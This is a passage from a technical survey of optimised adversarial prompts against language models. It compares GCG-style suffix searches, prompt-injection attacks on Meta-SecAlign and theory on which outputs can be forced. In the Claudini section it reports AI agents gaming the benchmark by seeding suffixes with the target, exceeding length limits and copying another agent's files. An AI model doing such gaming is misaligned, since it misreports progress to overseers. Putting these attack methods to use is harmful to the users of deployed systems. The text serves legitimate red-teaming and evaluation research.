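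Jones and colleagues searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would produce targets of one, two or three tokens taken from offensive online comments. All the searches they tried failed on most of the three-token targets. Some of these may be impossible for GPT-2 to produce with any short prompt, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates on only the targets that at least one search reached in at least one run. On those, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, AutoPrompt 29% and the attack of Guo and colleagues 4%. These figures leave out any reachable target that every search missed, which inflates them, and Carlini and colleagues' tests suggest that there could be many such targets.

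How likely a model already is to write the target matters at least as much as the target's length. The targets in Carlini and colleagues' tests were short, but the model produced them only once in a million tries, and ARCA missed most of them. Ho and colleagues' experiments show how much easier it is to force a target when the input already supports it. They gave models a passage containing a false statement, for example that the BBC develops macOS, and asked who develops macOS. They kept only the questions on which the model rejected the false statement, so the success rate before the attack was zero. They then used GCG to find a 20-token suffix for the passage that made the model give the passage's answer and stop.

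They tested three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On passages that repeated the false claim throughout, the attack succeeded on nearly all the questions, including 176 of 180 (97.8%) for Gemma-2-9B. The search took 100 steps, a fifth as many as Zou and colleagues used. The attack also succeeded on most questions when the passage was real web text with one name replaced and the rest still described the truth.

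Most of this success came from the passage. When Ho and colleagues masked the false answer in the passage, the effect largely disappeared, and when they replaced it with another name, the model gave that name instead. The suffix made the model answer from the passage and did not supply the answer itself. The effect also depended on the kind of question. A suffix that had made a model name the BBC did not make it answer a question about which country the developer of macOS is based in, unless the search had included questions of that kind. An optimised suffix wasn't always necessary. The best of ten plain instructions to follow the passage succeeded on 99.4% of the questions for Gemma-2-9B, although Ho and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, and success varied greatly with the wording.

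The scoring method also affects these rates. Models often mentioned the false answer while rejecting it, so a program that searched for that answer, or checked the first few tokens, would have counted successes even without a suffix. Ho and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5, read each answer in full, and its judgments agreed almost perfectly with those of a person who labelled 2,265 of the answers.

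Longer triggers tend to succeed more often, up to a point. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, a tenfold increase in tokens roughly tripled the success rates. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens on a harmless target, making Gemma-2-2B answer in German. Longer suffixes did better at first, but beyond 20 tokens they added computing time and very little success. The experiment had only 30 prompts. Its search also aimed to reproduce a change to the model's internal activations, and making that change directly produced German on only 90% of the prompts, which limited how well any suffix could do. With a fixed number of search steps, a longer trigger also gets fewer changes per token. Over 500 steps, GCG changes each token 25 times on average in a 20-token trigger, but only ten times in a 50-token trigger.

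The trigger's position can matter more than its length. Carlini and colleagues used ARCA to find 30-token triggers that would make LLaMA produce a phrase of one to three tokens. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when the trigger came after the user's question and 2% when it came before. The figures for GPT-2 were 84% and 67%. An attacker who can edit one review in the middle of a long prompt is therefore less likely to succeed than one who writes the last line.

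### Refinements in 2026

Recent work mostly keeps GCG's loop and improves one part of it. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the shortlist. GCG ranks tokens by the estimated fall in the loss, which can be large because a token lies in the direction in which the loss falls fastest or simply because it is far away, where the estimate is least reliable. In the invented example, "cold" is at $(0, 0)$, with a loss of 3 and a gradient of $(-1, -1)$, and the candidates are "tepid" at $(4, -1)$ and "mild" at $(1, 1)$. The third column gives the cosine of the angle between each move and the steepest downhill direction, where 1 means a perfect match.

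| Candidate | Estimated fall in loss | Match in direction | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tepid" | 3 | 0.51 | 8 |
| "mild" | 2 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

GCG ranks "tepid" first, although it would raise the loss to 8. Xu and colleagues first keep the 256 tokens that match best in direction, then favour those with a large estimated fall in loss. GCG would also have rejected "tepid" when it computed the exact loss, so the benefit of their method is that it wastes fewer tests.

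The new ranking raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. The second change, to the objective, made the loss also account for what the model writes after the opening, which raised the success rate to 100% in about 250 steps. Improving the objective helped more than improving how tokens are chosen, as it did with the reward over whole replies.

Xu and colleagues compared the full method with I-GCG, an earlier refinement of GCG. Both used 20-token suffixes, the same starting suffix and up to 1,000 steps per request.

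| Model | I-GCG, success (average steps) | TAO-Attack, success (average steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68% (604) | 92% (305) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-0.2 | 80% (406) | 100% (86) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% (66) | 100% (21) |

A TAO-Attack step takes 6.1 to 7.1 seconds, compared with 5.7 for I-GCG, so the saving in time is slightly smaller than the saving in steps. When the attacks started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, I-GCG and TAO-Attack both reached 100% success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for plain GCG. The GCG result is close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported three years earlier, so the improvement since 2023 comes from the attacks and not from a change in how researchers measure this model.

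Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, try to reduce the computation in each GCG step. Instead of running the model backward once per step to get the gradient, they train a linear formula to predict it from values the model computes partway through its forward run. They use the prediction only to draw up the shortlists. GCG still picks each swap by its exact loss, so a poor prediction can waste tests but can't make the search accept a bad swap. The formula doesn't need to be very accurate. In a related test that altered embeddings directly, the cosine between the predicted and true gradients was only about 0.4.

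They gave both versions a small budget of 25 steps, with 64 tokens on each shortlist, and tested them on 320 requests.

| Model (year of release) | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (2024) | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B (2025) | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The differences in success rate are within the margin of error, but the version with predicted gradients found successful suffixes about twice as fast. The search does not account for all of these successes, since a suffix of unoptimised random tokens succeeded on 8.1% of the requests to Llama 2 and 5.9% of those to Qwen 2.5. The attacker has to train a new formula for each model and each type of target, which is worthwhile only over many attacks.

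Qwen 3 4B, the newest of the three models, was the hardest to attack. Neither version of the attack succeeded against it on a second set of 100 requests. The attacks ran for only 25 steps, so the failures may reflect the small budget more than the model, as Carlini and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 suggest.

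## Comparisons that hold the computing budget fixed

Nearly every attack described so far beat its predecessors in the paper that introduced it. These results can't be combined into a ranking, because each paper chose its own models, targets, trigger lengths and numbers of steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif also point out that papers often introduce a new search method together with a new objective, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the search.

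The problem predates attacks on large language models, and *Searching for a Search Method* described it in 2020 for word-swap attacks on classifiers. For example, the TextFooler paper compared its attack with Alzantot and colleagues' attack, although the two used different filters for acceptable edits. To measure the effect of such differences, the 2020 study ran the same search methods with three sources of substitute words. The table gives success rates against a BERT classifier that labels reviews positive or negative. Because there are only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

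| Search method | Neighbours in embedding space | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

Particle swarm, which steers a population of edited texts toward the best ones found so far, beat greedy search by 3 to 12 percentage points but needed 17 to 25 times as many queries. Switching greedy search from embedding neighbours to HowNet added 54 points, though each word source came with its own constraints, so the word list was not the only difference. An attack that pairs a slightly better search with a more permissive word list will therefore look like a large advance.

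Attacks on language models have the same problem. I-GCG, the refinement of GCG that Xu and colleagues used as their baseline, beat plain GCG in the paper that introduced it. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, reran both on Llama-2-7B-Chat to find one suffix that works on many requests, and I-GCG succeeded 29.8% of the time against 43.7% for GCG. They also found that dividing a fixed number of steps among many short searches worked better than using them all in one long search. Xiao and colleagues were introducing their own attack, so their comparison needs the same caution as the others.

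### Counting operations

To compare search methods alone, a study has to use the same model, targets, trigger length and amount of computation for each. Computation is the hardest to hold equal. The number of steps is a poor measure of it because one GCG step runs the model more than 500 times, while a step of a relaxation method may run it once or twice. Running time is also a poor measure because it depends on the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their own version of GCG and a popular public version, nanoGCG, with identical settings on 45 tasks. Both reached similar average losses (0.60 and 0.63), but theirs took about 60 minutes per run and nanoGCG took 149.

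Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore cap the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out. So do Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) in *Claudini*, a study in which AI agents write new attack algorithms. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $n$ tokens, a forward run costs about $2Nn$ operations and a backward run about $4Nn$. One GCG step, with its gradient and 512 candidates, therefore costs

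$$6Nn + 512 \times 2Nn = 1{,}030\,Nn$$

On a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of about 73 tokens, 500 steps of the attack take $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which Ben-Tov and Sharif chose as their cap. Computing the gradient accounts for less than 1% of these operations.

### Fourteen searches on four models

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 search methods on four open models released between 2024 and 2026: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B-it and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each search had to find a 20-token suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed text. They used 15 requests of a kind that developers train models to refuse and ran each method from three random starting points per request, giving 45 tasks per model and 180 in all.

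For each task they ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks. Averaging the losses themselves would let a few hard targets dominate the result. A standard test gives the critical difference, the smallest gap between two mean ranks that is unlikely to be due to chance. With $K$ methods and $N$ tasks it is

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6N}} = 3.35\sqrt{\frac{14 \times 15}{6 \times 180}} \approx 1.48$$

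where $q$ is a constant that depends on $K$ and on the significance level, here 5%.

The last column of the table uses the formula above to estimate how many steps each method can take with the same amount of computation as 500 GCG steps. The estimate assumes that a step consists only of computing the gradient and testing the candidates.

| Method | Mean rank | How it chooses swaps | Steps for the same computation |
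|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | About 3 | Like GCG, with small changes and 128 candidates per step | 2,000 |
| MAC | About 3.5 | Like GCG, with a running average of past gradients and 256 candidates | 1,000 |
| GCG | About 4.5 | Gradient shortlist, 512 candidates | 500 |
| RAL | About 5 | Like PAL, with random numbers in place of the gradient and 32 candidates | 8,000 |
| HotFlip | Last | Makes the swap with the best estimate and tests nothing | 86,000 |

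PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough to be statistically significant. MAC's lead over GCG is not significant, nor is GCG's lead over RAL, which never uses a gradient. PAL and MAC both test fewer candidates per step than GCG, so they can take more steps on the same computing budget, which may explain part of their advantage. HotFlip could take far more steps than any of them but did significantly worse than every other method, probably because it never computes the exact loss of a swap.

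Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined PAL's settings with MAC's running average. In the enlarged table of 15 methods, the hybrid had the best mean rank, 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. These gaps are smaller than the critical difference of 1.60, so the three are statistically tied. A paper that introduced the hybrid with a few favourable examples could easily have presented it as the new best attack.

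The ranking of the methods was fairly stable. With a tenth of the computation, it still had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking at the full budget. With a thirtieth, the correlation fell to 0.58, although PAL stayed first and HotFlip last. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can match them with queries. In this test, the attack adds a trigger to a passage to push it up the search results. The resulting ranking of the 14 methods had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the first test.

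The benchmark measures loss, but an attacker cares about what the model writes. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a judge model score the replies, and methods that ranked higher by loss also tended to rank higher by judged success, with a correlation of 0.90. Because this correlation is between averages for 14 methods, it supports using loss to choose a method, but a low loss on one request is weaker evidence that the attack on that request worked. Mean rank also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, since a mean rank of 3 would be the same whether the best attacks succeeded 5% or 95% of the time.

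### Changing the target and changing the loss

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search the same and varied the objective. They ran MAC on Gemma-3-12B-it, changed one part of the attack at a time, and tested each finished suffix on 100 new requests. Four of the changes were to the loss. One replaced it with a margin loss like the one T3 uses against classifiers, another ignored target tokens that the model was already likely to write, and two added terms that act on the model's internal workings. Judged by the median suffix, one of these did slightly better than the ordinary token-forcing loss and three did slightly worse.

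Changing the target string helped much more than changing the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif modified a copy of the model so that it no longer refused, then replaced the usual agreeable opening with the first 20 tokens of that copy's answer to the request. This raised the median score by more than half, probably because the model already assigns such text a higher probability than an opening written by someone else. When each search worked on ten requests at once, two of the altered losses also helped, reaching about 1.5 times the baseline, compared with about 2.9 times for the new targets.

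The experiment covers only one model and 15 requests, but its result is consistent with the gains that Geisler and colleagues got by scoring whole replies. Their reward and the new target strings both change which output the search aims for, whereas three of the four altered losses only pursue the same opening in a different way, and the fourth adds a term about refusal. An attacker who wants one exact sentence can't use this approach, because it changes the target.

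### Random strings as targets

Panfilov and colleagues drew ten random tokens for each target, so that the search got no help from the early words of a sentence. The input was only a 15-token suffix, and each attack could use $10^{17}$ operations. They implemented 33 published attacks and removed any parts designed to get past refusals, such as judge models or extra weight on the first word, leaving only the search.

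The researchers then gave the code and results of all 33 attacks to an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Claude Code. The agent wrote a new attack, ran it on five random targets and read the resulting loss, then repeated this about 100 times. It started on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the researchers moved it to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled. For comparison, they used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, to tune the 25 best published attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 trials for each.

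The table gives average losses on new random targets, where lower is better. The agent had not worked on the last two models.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's attack (version 82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
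| GCG, original settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| ADC, original settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |

(The I-GCG in this table is a different attack from the one Xiao and colleagues reran. Two groups chose the same name.)

The losses are averages per target token. A loss of 0.27 corresponds to a typical probability of 76% per token, and a loss of 7.62 to 0.05%. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce a ten-token target only if the average loss is below about 0.07. So the agent's attack probably made Qwen-2.5-7B produce a good share of the target strings, and GCG with its original settings probably succeeded on very few.

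The agent's attack had the lowest average, but the agent did less well on Llama-2-7B, where it had run 44 of its experiments. On that model, even GCG with its original settings did better than the agent's attack, and tuned GCG beat every one of the agent's attacks in the final comparison.

### Tuning, and tuning too closely

The GCG rows show how much tuning can improve a baseline. With its original settings, GCG ranked eighth among the 33 published attacks. Tuning lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, level with the second-best untuned attack, TAO-Attack, which Xu and colleagues published three years after GCG. The comparison left out TAO-Attack's new objective, which produced most of its gains in Xu and colleagues' own tests. Even so, a paper that tunes its new attack and runs GCG as published could report an improvement of this size without any new idea.

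Tuning can also overfit an attack to one model. Optuna tuned the attacks only on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the settings it found for ADC cut the loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four. Panfilov and colleagues tested 12 tuned attacks on all five models, and tuning lowered the average loss of nine and raised that of three. The agent's method was less specialised, perhaps because it had to work on three models in turn.

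Attacks can also overfit to the targets used for tuning. The loss rose from 1.70 on those targets to 2.45 on new ones for Optuna's best settings, from 1.06 to 2.10 for an agent running on GPT-5.5, and from 1.89 to 3.64 for an agent running on GLM 5.1. The GPT-5.5 agent's attack was much better than the Optuna-tuned baseline on the tuning targets but only slightly better on the new ones.

### Old ideas in new combinations

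The agent's best attack combines two published methods, ADC and LSGM. ADC, a relaxation method, optimises several blends of tokens in parallel and narrows each blend toward single tokens as the model gets more of the target right. LSGM changes how the gradient flows back through a transformer, where each layer adds a correction to a running signal. It shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through the corrections, which gives more weight to the part that follows the signal directly. The agent's sixth version combined the two methods and already beat the best result from Optuna's trials. The agent spent most of its remaining versions adjusting settings.

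An agent running on a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination with different settings. Its loss on new targets was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the Claude agent. The library of published attacks was essential to these results. When the Claude agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents' few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random. None of these ideas produced the lowest loss.

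Panfilov and colleagues then tested the attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in a section of the input marked as untrusted. The attacker placed a plain instruction and a 20-token suffix at the end of that section to make the model write "Hacked" instead of answering the user. The best attacks from the Claude and Kimi agents succeeded on all 50 test inputs, and the best of the tuned human-designed attacks succeeded on 41 (82%). On the 8B version, the Kimi agent's attack succeeded 92% of the time and the Claude agent's 84%.

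The agents had never worked on this model, task or target, so the result is good evidence that they had not merely fitted their attacks to random strings. But one word is a much easier target than ten random tokens. Panfilov and colleagues also fed the suffixes to the model as tokens. Some suffixes would split into different tokens if they were written out as text and tokenized again, so an attacker who can only paste text into a document might succeed less often.

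### Low losses without better attacks

The GPT-5.5 agent reached the lowest loss on random targets with a method that was worthless as an attack. The suffix had 15 tokens and the target only ten, so the agent started the search from a suffix that already contained the target. The model then only had to repeat a string, and the loss on new targets fell to 0.04. Jones and colleagues had barred prompts from sharing tokens with the target to prevent this. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop and left that version out of their main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut did worse than the tuned human-designed attacks.

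In another run, the Claude agent stopped finding improvements and began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, try many random seeds and start each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on new inputs. The GPT-5.5 agent once found the files of a Claude agent working on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers rewound the run. Human authors can make most of these mistakes too, though less conspicuously, for instance by reporting the best of many seeds.

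### Do attacks need the gradient?

The two benchmarks disagree about how well gradient-free attacks perform. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, RAL nearly matched GCG. In Panfilov and colleagues' benchmark, the best gradient-free attack, a genetic algorithm, had an average loss of 10.51, far worse than GCG's 4.43. Panfilov and colleagues did not test RAL, and they removed the hand-written starting text that one of the other gradient-free attacks relies on. The difference in targets may explain more of the disagreement. When the target is a plausible opening, many random swaps probably make it slightly more likely, but when the target is a random string, useful swaps are rare and the gradient makes them easier to find.

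Other evidence on whether GCG needs the gradient is also divided. Geisler and colleagues found that random swaps weakened GCG on Llama 3 8B, while Ciosek and colleagues found no measurable loss when they replaced the gradient with a rough prediction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG for prompt injection against agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending an email. On two sets of tasks with Qwen3-4B, random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided swaps about 25%.

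### Attacks outside the benchmarks

Neither benchmark includes attacks in which one language model writes the text and revises it after seeing the target model's replies. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with such an attack, TAP, on 80 pairs of tasks. With text meant to work across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B and GCG 24.1%. For a single task, TAP took about 0.6 hours per run and GCG 1.5. These times probably understate TAP's computation, since OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote its attacks and would have run on OpenAI's servers. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead, TAP's success rate across many tasks fell to 10.7%, below GCG's.

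The rankings may not carry over to other uses of the same methods either. Panfilov and colleagues warn that an attack can do badly on random strings because it relies on something that matters only for ordinary text. Forcing a word into a translation, for example, differs from both benchmarks because the rest of the sentence must be preserved.

The rankings do not take stealth into account. Ben-Tov and Sharif excluded unusual characters but did not penalise gibberish. Two low-ranked attacks in their benchmark, BEAST and AdvDecoding, build the trigger one token at a time from words that a language model predicts are likely to come next. Their triggers should therefore read more naturally than GCG's, and both attacks stop after less than a tenth of the allowed computation. An attacker who has to get a review past a human moderator might prefer either of them to PAL.

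## What theory says about whether a chosen output can be reached

Carlini and colleagues ran tests on GPT-2 which showed that a search can fail to find a suitable input even when one exists. Theorists therefore ask separately whether such an input exists and how close a limited search can come to the best one.

### Counting triggers

With greedy decoding, a model gives exactly one output for each input. If the attacker can add $m$ tokens to an otherwise fixed input, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^m$ possible triggers and so at most $V^m$ different outputs. There are $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens, so the attacker can reach at most a fraction $V^{m-n}$ of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, five-token triggers can reach at most one in $3 \times 10^{23}$ of the ten-token strings. A ten-token target chosen at random is therefore almost certainly out of reach, whatever search method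 the attacker uses.

Sampling barely changes this. Each trigger can give at most ten outputs a probability of 10% or more, so if a 10% chance of success is enough, at most ten times as many outputs are reachable.

The count limits how many outputs are reachable but doesn't identify which ones. Ordinary sentences can be among them because the model already tends to write such text, and a few tokens may be enough to make it produce a long passage that it learned in training. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild et al., 2024) measures memorisation by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write a given text exactly. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares this measure to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

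Once the trigger is longer than the target, counting no longer shows that some targets are unreachable. This doesn't prove that a working trigger exists, since a model could answer most triggers with the same few outputs. A better reason to expect one is that a longer trigger can contain the target itself plus a few tokens that make the model repeat it, which worked for the GPT-5.5 agent. If the attacker may not use the target's own tokens, as in Jones and colleagues' test, this method isn't available, and counting can't show whether a working trigger exists.

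### How many tokens it takes to steer the next one

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used the term "reachable set" for the outputs that some added prompt can produce. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines. They tested the smallest target for a generator, a single token. Given Wikipedia snippets of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They built prompts of up to three tokens backwards, trying the whole vocabulary at each position, and used GCG for longer ones.

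| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in its ranking | 46.4% | – | – |

The failures in the last row can't be due to a shortage of prompts, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ ten-token prompts for each snippet, and there are only 65,536 possible targets. The search is a more likely cause, since GCG ran for only 34 steps at each prompt length, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used. The percentages are therefore minimums for the share of targets that can be reached.

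Likely tokens were easier to reach overall. But among the tokens from the whole ranking that the search did reach, those near the bottom did not need longer prompts than those near the top. Attacks on translators, by contrast, succeeded far less often for unlikely words when they had to preserve the rest of the sentence. Here only one token mattered, and the prompt could be gibberish.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Suppose the fixed text alone makes the layer produce some vector, and the attacker wants a vector that points in another direction. Let $r$ be the length of the part of the first vector at right angles to the desired one. The added tokens have to cancel that part, and the theorem shows that $k$ of them cannot if

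$$r > k\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest embedding the attacker may use. If $r = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, every prompt of 11 tokens or fewer must fail. From 12 tokens on, the theorem rules nothing out, but it doesn't promise success either.

Longer prompts reached more targets in the experiments, which is consistent with the theorem, and each extra token shrank the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. But the theorem can't predict a figure like 46.4%. It covers one layer out of dozens, and it concerns one exact vector, whereas the attack on the next token succeeds with any vector that gives the target the highest score. The formula for $\gamma$ also assumes the worst case inside an exponential, so the limit is often very loose.

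### How many target tokens each controlled token can force

Counting bits gives a rough estimate of how long a target an attacker can force. Choosing one token from 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. In the smallest Pythia model, an open language model built for research, an attacker who can set a token's embedding directly controls 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. If every input bit could determine one output bit, a single embedding could force about 525 target tokens.

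Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested a weaker version of this idea, in which it takes $\chi$ input bits to control one output bit. An attacker who controls $a$ embeddings of $d$ numbers, each with $p$ bits, should then be able to force

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

target tokens. Fort set the embeddings by gradient descent, used random tokens as targets, and took $t_{\max}$ to be the target length at which success falls to 50%.

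| Model | Numbers per embedding ($d$) | Target tokens per controlled embedding ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

Within each model, the number of forced tokens grew linearly with the number of controlled embeddings, as predicted. The prediction that $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $d$ holds only roughly. Pythia 2.8B has wider embeddings than Pythia 1.4B but a lower $\kappa$, and Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia 1.4B but a third of its $\kappa$. The meaning of 50% is also unclear. Fort defines success in the text as producing the whole target, but the graph captions describe the share of target tokens produced correctly. If the captions are right, the strings the attack forced in full were shorter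 than the table suggests.

An attacker who can only type has much less control than one who can change embeddings. In a second test on Pythia 70M, Fort replaced the first tokens of a 40-token text, going through the positions once and trying the whole vocabulary at each. To succeed half the time at forcing one, two or four random tokens, the attack had to replace about 12, 17 and 33 tokens, or roughly eight per target token. At the 22 input bits per output bit that embeddings needed, it would have had to replace about 22 per target token, so typed tokens were more efficient than the theory predicted. Fort attributes this to the model having learned from real tokens and never having seen arbitrary vectors.

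The eight-to-one ratio isn't fixed, though. Fort's search never revised a token after choosing it, and better searches need fewer tokens. In Panfilov and colleagues' benchmark, the best attack probably made Qwen-2.5-7B produce many of the random ten-token targets with only 15 attack tokens. By counting alone, a ratio close to one to one would be possible.

### An input for every output

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether a trained network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They proved that transformers are surjective if the attacker can set the embeddings freely.

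The proof uses the fact that each transformer layer rescales its input to a limited size, computes a correction from the rescaled version, and adds the correction to the original input. The rescaling keeps the correction within fixed bounds, however large the input. Suppose a layer worked on a single number and its correction always lay between −3 and 3. An input of 90 would give at most 93, and an input of 110 would give at least 107. Because the output changes smoothly with the input, some input between 90 and 110 would give exactly 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to vectors. Since each layer can produce any output, the whole stack can too.

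Training can't remove this property, because the proof relies on the architecture and not on the values of the weights. In a test on GPT-2, Jiang and Haghtalab searched for inputs that would produce 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, all written after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. They found inputs for all 45, as the theory predicts. But the attacker in this test is very powerful, because it can choose a new vector for every token of the output. Fort's attacker set one or a few vectors and then let the model write the rest.

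Neither condition holds when someone types a prompt. Typed tokens have fixed embeddings, which are a tiny fraction of all possible vectors, and a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that reading its own output can be enough to break the guarantee. Each output vector lies within some fixed distance $C$ of the input vector at the same position. If the model feeds its first output vector back in as the next input, its second output vector must lie within $C$ of the first, so no input can make those two vectors farther apart than $C$. Real language models feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead of the raw vector, so this proof doesn't show that any particular sentence is unreachable. But without its two conditions, the theorem can't settle whether a typed trigger can force "Best noodles in town".

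Their analysis suggests another reason for some of the failures in Bhargava and colleagues' last row. A model scores each token by multiplying its final vector with a vector stored for that token. If one token's stored vector lies exactly halfway between those of two others, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the highest, and greedy decoding never selects it. Jiang and Haghtalab's argument that an attacker can force a given token covers only tokens whose stored vectors stand apart from the rest.

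### How good a step-by-step search can be

Even when a suitable input exists, finding it may take too long. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studied a targeted attack on a classifier in which the attacker replaces up to $m$ words to maximize the target label's score. For a 100-word review with 15 substitutes for each word, there are about $10^{44}$ ways to replace 20 words.

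They proved that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time. The proof encodes a known hard puzzle, finding numbers in a list that add up to exactly $W$, as an attack. Each word contributes one number, its substitute contributes zero, and the classifier's score rises as the total approaches $W$, so finding the best edit solves the puzzle. But an attacker doesn't need to solve every case, so this result doesn't guarantee that any particular review is safe.

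Most attacks on classifiers are greedy: they make the change that helps most, then the next, and so on. This works well if changes have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Let $f(S)$ be the best target score the attacker can get by changing only the words in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, whenever $X$ is part of a larger set $Y$, a further word $w$ satisfies

$$f(X \cup \{w\}) - f(X) \;\geq\; f(Y \cup \{w\}) - f(Y)$$

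For example, replacing "cold" might raise the five-star score by 10 points in the original review, but by only 4 points after the attacker has replaced "rude".

If word changes have diminishing returns, greedy search gets at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the gain from the best possible edit of $m$ words. At any point in the search, making all $m$ of the best edit's changes would close the remaining gap between the current score and the best edit's score. At least one of those changes must therefore close at least $1/m$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $m$ rounds, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original, which is always below $1/e$, or about 37%.

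The guarantee applies to the score, not the success rate. If the target label needs a gain of 7 points to win and the best edit would give 10, an attack that meets the guarantee could gain only 6.3 and fail.

Lei and colleagues present proofs of submodularity for two simple classifiers. The first is a convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors called filters along the text. Its word windows don't overlap, its output weights are never negative, and substitute words never lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. Its memory is a single number, its weights are positive, and its activation function rises more and more slowly as its input grows.

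The result for the convolutional network also seems to hold only if each word has just one possible substitute. Suppose the network adds up the highest response of each of three filters, and the original words all give a response of zero.

| Original word | Substitute | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | "chilly" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "cold" | "cool" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "rude" | "brisk" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
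| "slow" | "calm" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker may change only "cold", the best score is 2, and allowing a change to "slow" as well does not raise it. If the attacker may change "cold" and "rude", the best score is still 2, but allowing a change to "slow" as well raises it to 3, with the substitutes "cool", "brisk" and "calm". Adding "slow" therefore gains more when the attacker can already change more words, although the network meets all the stated conditions. In such a network, a greedy search over pairs of words and substitutes is still guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best gain, instead of 63%.

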